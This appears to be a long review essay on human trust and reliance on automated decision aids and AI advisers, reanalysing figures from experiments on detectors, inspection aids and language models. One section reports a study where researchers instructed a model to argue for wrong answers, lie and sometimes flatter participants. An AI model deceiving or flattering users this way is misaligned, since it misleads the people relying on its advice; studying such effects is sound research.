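At first, nearly everyone checked everything. By the end, most people in each group had stopped checking the signal that had always been right but still checked the one that had misled them. This is good evidence that people can learn from visible outcomes which signals to check, even while they are busy tracking.

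People learned to rely on silence much sooner than they learned to comply with alarms. Sanchez attributes the delay to alarms being more noticeable. A simpler explanation is that silence was more than three times as common, so people had more chances to learn that it was safe. When all the errors came in the first half-hour, younger adults with a miss-prone system still didn't begin to accept its alarms until the second half-hour. A long run of correct alarms may have persuaded them more than the errors did.

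This learning left people unprepared for a different kind of error. The last error was always of the opposite kind to the first ten, and only 17 of the 140 participants in Sanchez's two experiments caught it. The participants had caught 54% of the other errors. People whose system had given only false alarms had stopped looking when no alarm sounded, so they usually hit a deer that appeared without a warning.

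It is less clear that they relied too much on the automation. A look lasted 0.87 seconds on average, and a person who had just centred the square had at least 2.2 seconds before it could reach the edge, so a well-timed look lost no points. But looking took effort, and to catch the one miss, they would have had to look during each of roughly 180 silent periods to save a single acre. The extra looks would be easier to justify in a real harvester, where a collision can put an expensive machine out of action mid-harvest.

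Sanchez suggests that farmers may have thought of collisions in this way. Twenty participants had experience with agricultural vehicles. Those who used the miss-prone system mostly kept checking its alarms for the full hour, unlike the younger adults without farming experience. Yet the farmers' trust ratings were no lower. Older adults also checked alarms more often than younger adults, although they said they trusted the system more.

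### Telling people how reliable the detector is

If people need most of an hour to learn from outcomes which signals to check, telling them might be quicker. Du and colleagues gave each of 60 people one of three descriptions of the drone detector. For the weaker version of the detector, they told one group that it was right 74% of the time overall. They told another group its predictive values, which are the chance that an alarm is real (54%) and the chance that there is no threat when the detector is silent (92%). They told the third group that it detected 87% of threats and stayed silent in 69% of safe cases.

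The third description is hard to use. A person who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real, and a detection rate of 87% doesn't give that probability. The detector gave an alarm for 13 of the 15 threats, but also for 11 of the 35 safe cases, so only 13 of its 24 alarms were real. To work this out from the two rates, people also need to know how common threats are, which Du and colleagues didn't tell them.

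| Description | Silences left unchecked, 74% detector | Silences left unchecked, 90% detector | Tracking score, 74% detector | Tracking score, 90% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 47% | 80% | 6.66 | 7.87 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 6.95 | 7.91 |
| Detection and silence rates | 38% | 60% | 5.97 | 7.08 |

People who knew the predictive values relied most on the detector's silence. They and the people who knew the overall success rate also tracked better than the third group. The descriptions made no significant difference to trust, compliance or detection. All three groups saw their detection result and both scores after every trial, but fifty trials with each detector were not enough for the third group to learn how safe it was to rely on its silence.

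Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as the ideal rates of dependence. By that standard, a person should leave 92% of the weaker detector's silences unchecked. But matching use to reliability is a poor standard here, as it is for other aids. If every silence looks the same, the person should check all of them or none, depending on whether a check is worth the attention it takes from tracking.

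The same reasoning applies to alarms. Participants acted on only 18% to 33% of the weaker detector's alarms without checking, and Du and colleagues say this was too few. In the scoring example, however, the best rate is zero, as long as a check loses them less than 1.6 points. Weighing the points may not be why participants checked, since they also said tracking was boring and they preferred looking at the photographs.

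### Better calibration or only more use?

In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang used nearly the same task to see how dependence changes with experience alone. They gave 41 people a detector that was right in 80 of 100 trials and told them nothing about its reliability. Participants again saw feedback after every trial. The detector raised an alarm in 30 trials and was right in 70% of them. It gave no alarm in the other 70 and was right in 84% of those.

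| Trials | Alarms followed unchecked | Silences left unchecked | Tracking score (of 250) | Detection score (of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 44% | 156 | 102 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 57% | 182 | 99 |
| 51–75 | 53% | 63% | 200 | 100 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 65% | 202 | 99 |

On average, compliance and reliance on silence both moved towards the detector's accuracy, an apparent improvement in calibration, but few individuals behaved like the average. In the last 25 trials, 16 people followed more than 90% of alarms unchecked, and 15 followed fewer than 10%. For silences, 20 people were above 90% and 6 were below 10%. Opposite habits partly cancelled out in the average, as they did for the light and heavy users of McFadden and colleagues' tracker.

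All-or-nothing use can be sensible. Under the same assumptions as in the scoring example, checking this detector would gain an average of 0.55 points when it is silent and 0.63 after an alarm. Neither gain is worth losing a point of tracking, so the best policy would be to follow the detector every time. Someone who did that would score about 99 for detection in 25 trials. Participants averaged the same score at the end, so they gave up very little in detection by checking less.

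The higher tracking scores are weaker evidence that people had learned when to depend on the detector. The scores rose by 29%, but the share of time people spent on the tracking display rose only from 89% to 94%, or about half a second per trial. Much of the improvement probably came from practice with the joystick.

Schuler and Yang also tested only one level of reliability. People may have checked less because they had learned that the detector was good enough, or because they were tired of checking. With a detector worth following, either reason would produce the same rise in use. Du and colleagues' participants depended more on the better of two detectors, but they had been told how good each one was. Sanchez's participants had to learn from outcomes, and they increased their use of one signal while continuing to check the other, which tiredness alone can't explain. Researchers could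 run a similar test for overall reliability by giving some people a good detector and others a poor one, without telling them which, and measuring whether dependence rises only with the good one.

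## Does showing whether a decision aid was right improve reliance on it?

People who make decisions without also having to do a tracking task can give their full attention to the advice and its result. They also see the advice whether or not they follow it, so when the right answer appears, they learn how good the advice was even if they rejected it. An operator who leaves a controller switched off never learns how well it would have performed. Showing people the right answers should therefore correct under-reliance on a decision aid as easily as over-reliance.

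Showing people whether a decision aid was right has not consistently improved their reliance on it in experiments. Feedback led people to use a good aid more in some experiments, but in another it did not change how much they used a poor one. It often left their stated trust unchanged. The results are easier to understand when we consider what people could have learned from the feedback they got.

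### The camouflaged soldiers

Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each for three quarters of a second. About half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment, an automated "contrast detector" first indicated whether a soldier was present, and the student then decided whether one was there. The researchers told students early on that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group.

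The students erred with probability 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and the pattern was the same at all three levels of reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students over-relied on the detector more than they under-relied on it, and attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it.

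But students who mostly ignored the detector could have produced the same figures. Suppose a student working alone would be wrong on 15% of the photographs, and switches to the detector's verdict on only 14% of those where the two disagree. When the detector is right, the student stays wrong on 86% of that 15%, or 13%. When the detector is wrong, the student is wrong on the same 15% plus 14% of the other 85%, or 27%. This student relies far too little on the 90% detector, which makes fewer errors than the student does. The calculation treats the published figures as simple error rates and assumes that the detector's mistakes did not fall on the harder photographs. We can't tell how much the detector misled the students without knowing their unaided answers.

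In other experiments, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's verdict. After the last photograph, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Of those who learned that the detector was far better, 81% still chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that made half as many errors as they did.

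Dzindolet and colleagues explain the contrast by when the advice appears. People who see it first can rely on it instead of looking carefully, so its errors pass into their decisions, whereas people who see it afterwards have already committed to an answer. This is plausible, but the experiments also measured different things. One measured small influences on 200 judgements, and the others measured a single choice between two records. A student could let the detector sway a few doubtful judgements and still want payment for their own work.

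The timing of the summary may have mattered as much as the order of the advice. Until the end, these students could see when the detector's answer differed from theirs, but not which answer was right. Suppose a student is right on 80% of 200 photographs and the detector on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 52 photographs, and the detector is right on 36 of those. A student who assumes that every disagreement is the detector's mistake will count 52 errors when it has made only 20. The one-line summary then has to correct an impression formed over all 200 photographs.

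The students also had little to lose by relying on themselves, since at those accuracies their own decisions would earn $4.00 on average and the detector's $4.50. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment said they trusted the detector less than themselves, but others had reasons unrelated to error counts. About 17% of students with an automated aid, and 44% of those whose aid was a previous participant, felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One wrote that earnings "should be based on how well I did or didn't do."

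More feedback did reduce under-reliance in a follow-up experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite. Students saw the detector's superior performance after every photograph, at the end of the session, or both.

### Seeing errors and hearing them explained

People often expect too much of an aid before they use it. In another of the soldier experiments, the researchers warned students that their aid was imperfect and asked how many errors it would make in 200 trials. The average guess was about 14 for an automated aid and 46 for a human one. Someone who expects 14 errors from a detector and sees 20 will be disappointed, even if they would have made 40 themselves.

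Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students first considered the decision aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them.

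Explaining why an aid makes errors can improve reliance by telling people when to expect them, which a count of errors cannot do. If students know that a contrast detector may mistake a shadow for a soldier, they can look for shadows before they accept an alarm. But if they can't pick out the shadows in three quarters of a second, the explanation only makes the errors seem more excusable. They will then follow the aid more often, whether it is right or wrong, which helps them if the aid is more accurate than they are and harms them if it is less accurate.

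### Why one failure outweighs several successes

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to rate their trust in an algorithmic aid after each of 40 decisions, to see how single outcomes change trust. The participants first looked at 150 pictures and did an unrelated memory exercise. In each trial they then saw two pictures, chose the one they thought they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, and gave a final answer. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often.

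Participants saw on screen whether their final answer was right. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, they could also work out whether the algorithm had been right. The table gives the average change in trust on a scale from 0 to 100. It leaves out two sequences that almost never happened, in which people changed an answer that matched the algorithm's.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
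|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own answers were the same, a wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance when the aid failed only once or twice among many successes. Yang and colleagues found it even when the aid failed up to 30% of the time.

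An unbiased learner would show this pattern too, so it need not reflect prejudice against machines. Someone who correctly expects an aid to be right 80% of the time is much more surprised by a failure than by a success. Under both the Bayesian formula and the delta rule, a failure then lowers the expectation four times as much as a success raises it. The ratio is 2.3 for an aid that is right 70% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. If failures and successes counted equally, trust in any aid that was right more than half the time would climb to the top of the scale.

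The participants did not behave exactly like this learner either. A learner with accurate expectations would gain three times as much trust from each success of the 70% aid as from each success of the 90% aid, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust. Still, final trust was higher for more reliable aids, averaging 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

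Trust can recover from a failure, but it takes several successes. A person who gives up a right answer because of wrong advice loses 5.0 points of trust. Regaining them takes about four successes if each one only confirms an answer the person already had right. The chance that the next four recommendations are all right is 66% with an aid that is 90% accurate but only 24% with one that is 70% accurate, so a poor aid will often fail again before trust recovers.

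### Judging advice by how things turned out

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision as worse if it ends badly. Yang and colleagues looked for it by comparing people who began with the right answer and then received wrong advice. Those who followed the advice lost 5.0 points of trust, while those who rejected it lost 3.7, although the advice was equally wrong. After correct advice, the final outcome made no significant difference (1.9 points against 1.6).

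The difference between 5.0 and 3.7 may not be due to outcome bias alone, because participants chose whether to follow the advice. They probably followed it more often when they trusted it more, and so had more trust to lose. Researchers could rule this out only by making the final outcome depend on chance instead of on the participant's choice.

Operators in a simulated process-control task lost trust in the automation after any sign of incompetence, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people who caught the algorithm's error still lost 3.7 points of trust, compared with 5.0 for people it misled. Since trust rose by 1.2 points when the algorithm was right, an aid would have to be right about 76% of the time to keep trust level among people who catch its errors, and about 81% of the time among people it misleads. A skilled person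 who catches every error may therefore keep trusting an aid that would lose the trust of someone it misled. That becomes a problem if the skilled person later has to use the aid without time to check it.

Right advice also raised trust more when it corrected a person's mistaken first answer (1.9 points) than when it repeated a correct one (1.2). Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and class it as a bias. Yet it seems fairly reasonable, since advice that agrees with a correct first answer is less surprising when it turns out to be right, and it has not improved the answer.

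### A better aid and a worse one

Yang and colleagues measured trust but not whether feedback improved people's use of the aid. An experiment with 80 students at Tel Aviv University tested this by giving some of them an aid that performed better than they did and others one that performed worse. The students acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. They made 60 decisions alone and then 200 with an automated system that said "Sort out" or "Pass". Half of the students saw after each decision whether they had been right.

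The researchers reported performance as d′, which measures how well people tell faulty products from intact ones. The table gives these figures as approximate percentages of correct decisions, assuming that students did not generally favor either answer.

| System | Student alone | System alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the student | 81% | 90% | 84% | 89% |
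| Worse than the student | 81% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

With the better system, feedback brought students almost up to the level they would have reached by always following the system's advice. With the worse system, feedback made no difference to their performance, and they did slightly worse than they had alone. Feedback increased students' use of the advice overall, by an amount that did not differ reliably between the two systems. The students may therefore have learned to follow advice more, which was appropriate only for those with the better system.

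All the students had received feedback during practice, which included 80 decisions with the system, so the experiment compared people who kept getting feedback with people who stopped getting it. The effect on the better system is impressive because both groups had already had a chance to see how good it was.

Students kept following some of the worse system's advice even though they apparently knew it was worse than they were. After practice, they rated their trust in it at an average of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for confidence in their own decisions. Their trust then fell to 2.3. The researchers suggest that people treat an aid as a team member and feel they should take some of its advice while also contributing something themselves. That would explain why students used the good system too little and the poor one too much.

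Students might have benefited from using the poor system, although the researchers had expected them to do best by ignoring it. If its errors were unrelated to the length of the bars, a student who let it decide only the closest calls could have reached about 84%. In that case, the students' mistake was following it on the wrong decisions. They could hardly have learned this from their scores, because a student would need roughly 2,000 decisions with the system and 2,000 without it to clearly distinguish the difference between 79% and 81% from chance.

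The ratings fit poorly with the idea that people compare trust with self-confidence, as operators do in Gao and Lee's model. Feedback changed behaviour but did not significantly change trust in either system. Students who trusted the system more after practice were more inclined to accept its "Pass" verdicts (a correlation of 0.31), but their self-confidence did not predict how they used it. Feedback raised their confidence in their decisions, from 3.2 to 4.0 with the better system, but they had made those decisions with the system's help, so the increase doesn't show that they thought more highly of their own skill. Single questions with five possible answers are also an imprecise way to test a theory about the difference between trust and self-confidence.

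### When reliability changes

Relying on an aid appropriately is harder when its reliability changes, because people have to abandon what they have learned. Two experiments from Dalhousie University in Canada used almost the same task, but only one gave outcome feedback. In both, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange when the split was 51 to 49. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

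Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave participants no feedback. Participants answered alone, saw the aid's advice and answered again, so the researchers could count how often they switched answers when the aid disagreed. Among the 80 people in the analysis, trust stayed flat and did not differ between the groups, but switching rose by about 2 percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about 3 points per block as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

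People could have sensed the change without seeing any right answers, because a better aid would agree with them more often. Someone who is right 65% of the time will agree with an aid that is right half the time on 50% of the images, and with a perfect aid on 65% of them.

But the change in switching doesn't prove that anyone learned anything. Suppose a person switches in 50% of disagreements when their first answer was wrong, because they tend to be less sure of it, and in 30% when it was right, and these rates never change. With an aid that was right 50% of the time, their first answer was wrong in 35% of disagreements, so they switch 37% of the time. With a perfect aid, their first answer was wrong in all of them, so they switch 50% of the time. Their switching rises by 13 points even though their habits stayed the same. The trends Holland and colleagues found add up to about 10 to 15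 points over the experiment.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, told 80 people the true answer after every trial. Trust again stayed flat, although the researchers had expected it to follow reliability. People whose aid started out perfect and ended up no better than a coin toss trusted it more throughout than people whose aid did the reverse. The second group's trust stayed lower even though they could see that their aid made no errors in the last 50 trials.

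The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test seems to have treated each person's repeated ratings as independent. That exaggerates how much evidence 80 people provide. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, because trust fell in both groups in an earlier experiment without feedback. But trust was just as stable in the 2024 experiment, which also gave no feedback.

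Final accuracy in the 2025 experiment did follow the aid's reliability, especially in the group that started with the perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as people continuing to rely on the aid, perhaps complacently. But they did not measure reliance directly, and accuracy would have followed reliability even if people had never adjusted their use of the aid. For example, someone who is right 65% of the time alone and sides with the aid in half of all disagreements would be right about 58% of the time with an aid that is right half the time, and about 83% of the time with a perfect one.

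These flat ratings are hard to reconcile with the ship-classification experiments that Strickland and colleagues analysed, where most students' estimates followed changes in reliability after a delay. One difference is that Strickland's students gave a probability, while people in the Dalhousie experiments said how far they agreed that they could trust the system. Someone may notice that an aid has improved and still hesitate to call it trustworthy after watching it fail for half an hour. The Dalhousie researchers also asked for ratings only once every ten trials, so they could have missed short-lived changes.

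### Which mistakes can feedback correct?

Feedback about decision aids comes in several forms, and each answers only some of the questions that a person needs to ask.

| What people receive | What they can learn from it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors by the person and the aid | Which of them is better overall | Which advice to reject |
| The right answer after each decision | How often the aid is right, and whether that is changing | Why it was wrong, unless the errors have something visible in common |
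| A reason why the aid makes errors | Where to expect them | How often they happen |
| A warning that their trust is inappropriate | That they should change something | Which advice is wrong |

In Tel Aviv, students with the better system needed to learn to use it more, which is easy to learn from seeing repeated right answers. The other students needed to learn to use their system only for close calls, and they did not learn this from 200 "right" or "wrong" messages. People can learn such a rule from outcomes only if they notice which cases the aid gets right and remember enough of them to see a pattern.

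Even people who have learned whether to rely on an aid may not act on that knowledge. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three kinds of error. People make recognition errors when they don't realise they can choose between automatic and manual operation, appraisal errors when they misjudge how good each option is, and action errors when they know which is better but choose the other. Seeing results can correct a misjudgement, but a student who knows the aid is better and still wants to earn coupons by their own work has no misjudgement to correct.

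Competition may be one reason why people knowingly choose the worse option. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, proposed that the more people have invested in doing well without automation, the less willing they become to use it. They call this a John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. If they are right, showing people their own errors beside the machine's could backfire by presenting the choice of an aid as a contest they have lost.

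Telling people to be more careful didn't work well either in a University of Western Australia experiment reported in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025). Participants managed missions by uncrewed vehicles and accepted or rejected automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some received feedback telling them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. This did not make them more accurate in accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. A more transparent version of the system improved their accuracy, and participants also decided faster and reported a lower workload.

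People in the Australian experiment received feedback with a warning to check the advice, but checking helps only if they can find something that distinguishes good advice from bad. Greater transparency can give them that information about the current case before they decide. It did not make the warning more effective, though, since people who had both benefited no more from transparency than people who had transparency alone.

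## Do people learn when to trust AI advice?

The aids in the camouflaged-soldier and product-inspection experiments gave only a verdict. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can also give reasons and answer objections. If its wrong answers come with weaker arguments, people might learn how far to trust it from the conversation, without seeing the right answers.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with preregistered hypotheses and analyses, to test whether people learn when to trust AI advice. People who saw the right answers relied less on a model that kept getting things wrong, but those who didn't see the answers relied on it as much as on a model that was always right.

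### Five conversations with a model

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and many had surprising answers. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first experiment, participants got 49% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

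Participants then discussed five of the questions with a model, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the model might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, a helpful model always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one did each half the time. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched.

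The first two experiments had 123 and 128 undergraduates, and only those in the first saw the right answer after each conversation. In both, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third experiment, 420 undergraduates were randomly assigned to see the right answers or not. The fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer there.

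| Experiment and fifth question | Right answers shown? | Switched after a helpful record | Switched after a mixed record | Switched after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third: confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback made the difference, because people were randomly assigned to receive it or not. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so people without feedback apparently learned nothing useful from the model's record.

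In the third experiment, feedback cut the share of people misled by the model from 48% to 21% when the model had a bad record, but raised it from 38% to 67% when the model had a good one. Averaged over the two records, the model misled 44% of people with feedback and 43% without. Feedback taught people which adviser had been reliable, but it didn't help them recognise a wrong answer from an adviser they had good reason to trust.

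The 61% in the first experiment may be weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems, even though these people had just seen the model get four questions wrong in a row. They were so unsure of their own answers that, by Jones and colleagues' estimate, about 40% would have switched by chance. A strong initial expectation could explain much of the rest. Under the Bayesian formula, with S at 10, someone who expected the model to be right 80% of the time would still expect 57% after four errors, which is close to what an unsure person could expect from their own answer.

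About half the participants in the third experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a wrong hint after four right ones, and 6% followed it after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversations misled more people than hints did, but the adviser's record had a broadly similar effect in both cases. People seem to have learned a simple rule about how often the adviser was right, which they could learn without hearing any arguments.

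### Noticing errors without distrusting the adviser

People without feedback could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. In the second experiment, when the model disagreed with them in one of the first four conversations, they switched to a helpful model's answer 83% of the time and to an unhelpful model's answer 53% of the time. Afterwards they also rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the helpful one). Yet they followed both models equally on the fifth question.

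Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. People who don't know the right answer can't tell from a disagreement alone who is wrong.

People resisted false claims better when they were more confident in their own answers. Across the four experiments, when people were 50% confident in their answer, a model arguing for a true answer had almost no advantage over one arguing for a false answer. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 percentage points. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

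Even with feedback, people could not tell why a model kept giving wrong answers. Those who had talked to the unhelpful model in the first experiment rated two explanations about equally likely: that it had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The cause matters because a model that makes mistakes about physics may still give good advice about cooking, while one instructed to mislead its users may be unsafe on any subject.

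### When agreement stands in for accuracy

A person who never sees the right answer can still see how often an adviser agrees with them. For questions with two possible answers, and errors that are unrelated to each other, the expected rate of agreement is:

agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

Here p is the person's accuracy and a is the adviser's. Agreement is a useful sign of a good adviser only if the person is usually right.

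| Person's accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 50% |
| 55% | 54% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 50% |

Someone who is right 80% of the time will soon notice that the better adviser agrees with them more often. Someone who is right 55% of the time would need hundreds of questions to notice a difference. Jones and colleagues' participants were right roughly that often when they felt very confident. Someone who is right 30% of the time will find that the worse adviser agrees with them more often, and may trust that adviser more.

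Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, showed that people use a model's agreement with them to judge how far to rely on it. Participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. In the first 20 cases, chosen because people tend to feel confident about them, the model agreed with the usual human answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. Nobody saw any outcomes. In the next ten cases, participants relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often.

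The confident answers in those first 20 cases included some that most people get wrong, so people could come to trust a model because it made the same mistakes they did. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on a model that shares their biases and under-rely on one that could correct them.

In Lu and Yin's second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. After that, their reliance mostly followed the accuracy figure, and how often they had agreed with the model no longer had much effect. So people may use agreement only because they have nothing better, and a single summary of outcomes can replace it. But Lu and Yin also point out that agreement can contain useful information, which people may ignore once they have an accuracy figure.

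Participants in Jones and colleagues' study could not learn whether a model was helpful from how often it agreed with them. The researchers chose four opening questions that each participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. A helpful model agreed with the two right answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones, while an unhelpful model did the reverse, so both agreed with the participant twice. This design controls for agreement, but people who know a subject fairly well could learn more from agreement than these participants could. The lack of learning without feedback may therefore be close to a worst case.

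People can also read too much into agreement between parts of the same system. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that participants relied more on the AI when its separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications agreed, although agreement did not indicate that the AI was right. Two assessments from the same model can share the same error, so the second may add little evidence.

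### Learning from human advisers

In some experiments with human advisers, people learned whom to rely on without seeing the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe one by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people guessed the years of historical events and received advice as an estimate with a range. A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, suggests that the adviser doesn't know. Anyone who knows roughly when the US constitution was signed can see that an estimate of 1450 is wrong. An estimate of 1778 is close enough to the true date, 1787, that it might help a person remember it.

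People have fewer such clues when there are only two possible answers, because a wild guess and a near miss look the same. A language model can also make an implausible answer sound reasonable. When the models in these experiments argued for wrong answers, they made false statements in 94% of conversations, and more often began by acknowledging the person's point of view. People were more likely to switch if the model flattered them in its first message. The researchers did not control whether the models flattered people, so the flattery may not have caused the switching.

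An adviser's confidence can also help people judge whether to trust the advice. In a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This helps people find good advisers if they are usually right themselves and if good advisers are more confident when they are right. People can't use confidence this way with a fluent model that sounds equally sure of everything.

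In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online and compared a language model with human advisers. Of the 263 people who received advice, some talked to the model and others to another participant. All saw the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 90% switched to the model's answer if it had been right every time, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

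This doesn't show that people learn better from machines than from experts. The researchers assigned answers to the human advisers at random, and the advisers often knew little about the subject. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. For example, one said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Their listeners had good reason to doubt them despite a perfect record, and a doctor or an engineer would presumably have made a better case.

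People relied heavily on the model from the start. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their evidence that trust can be lost is stronger than their evidence that it can't be gained. After four right answers, the share who switched to the model's answer rose only from 83% to 90%, which could be chance. But the model's answer was true more often in the first conversations than in the fifth, so it was easier to defend in the first. In a fairer but unplanned comparison, the share rose from 74% to 90%.

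People may also gain little trust in an AI when it corrects a person's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned university courses with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the error. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. The error lowered trust in the adviser, but the correction did not raise trust in the AI. Each person had only one interaction, so the result may apply more to a single success than to a long record.

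### How far quiz questions go

Jones and colleagues' participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so they had little to lose by being wrong, and they couldn't look anything up. Someone asking about a medicine or a mortgage may care more, check other sources and come back to the same model for months. The study can't show how people learn over months because it covered only five conversations in one sitting.

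The models were also unusual, because a commercial assistant is rarely wrong every time and its errors are usually not deliberate. People would find it much harder to learn from outcomes when to trust a model that is wrong one time in 20. But they might find its wrong answers easier to resist if it argued for them less convincingly than a model instructed to persuade.

Testing people on difficult questions probably exaggerates how easily they give in to advice, but it is partly realistic because people tend to ask for advice when they don't know the answer. Jones and colleagues note that people are then poorly placed to spot an error.

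### Outcomes compared with explanations

Before language models became common, many researchers hoped that people would use AI better if they could see how it reached its conclusions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of showing people explanations and showing them outcomes, in two experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw which facts had influenced the AI, some saw the actual outcome after each revision, and some saw both or neither.

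The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If a person's first estimate is 30% and the AI's is 70%, a final estimate of 50% means the person gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A final estimate of 80% is beyond the AI's and gives a weight of 1.25, while 20% is a move away from the AI's and gives −0.25.

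Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller, inconsistent effects. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so relying on it more should have reduced their errors, but feedback clearly did so in only one of the two experiments.

People with feedback also overshot the AI's estimate more often (21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback) and moved away from it more often (7%, compared with 3%). They tended to move away after following the AI and finding that their own first estimate had been closer. An AI that is better on average will still often be less accurate than a person on a single couple, so reacting to each such case makes the next estimate worse. Very large overshoots also increased errors. Average reliance therefore improved more than accuracy did, much as it did for the person in the invented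 example who follows more of all the advice.

### Reported beliefs that do not change

People don't always seem to revise their expectations of an AI, even when they see every outcome. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 US adults to work with an AI assistant on grammar, travel plans and questions about pictures. The assistant's scripted answers were right 30% of the time for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. In each of 30 trials, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. Either way, they then saw both its answer and the right one, so the feedback was not selective. Finally, they estimated the chance that its next answer would be right.

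Expectations carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 percentage points more accuracy that people expected from the assistant at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. Some carry-over is reasonable because the assistant was the same, but someone who has just seen it answer nine out of ten picture questions correctly is likely to expect too much of it on grammar questions, where it will get only three out of ten right.

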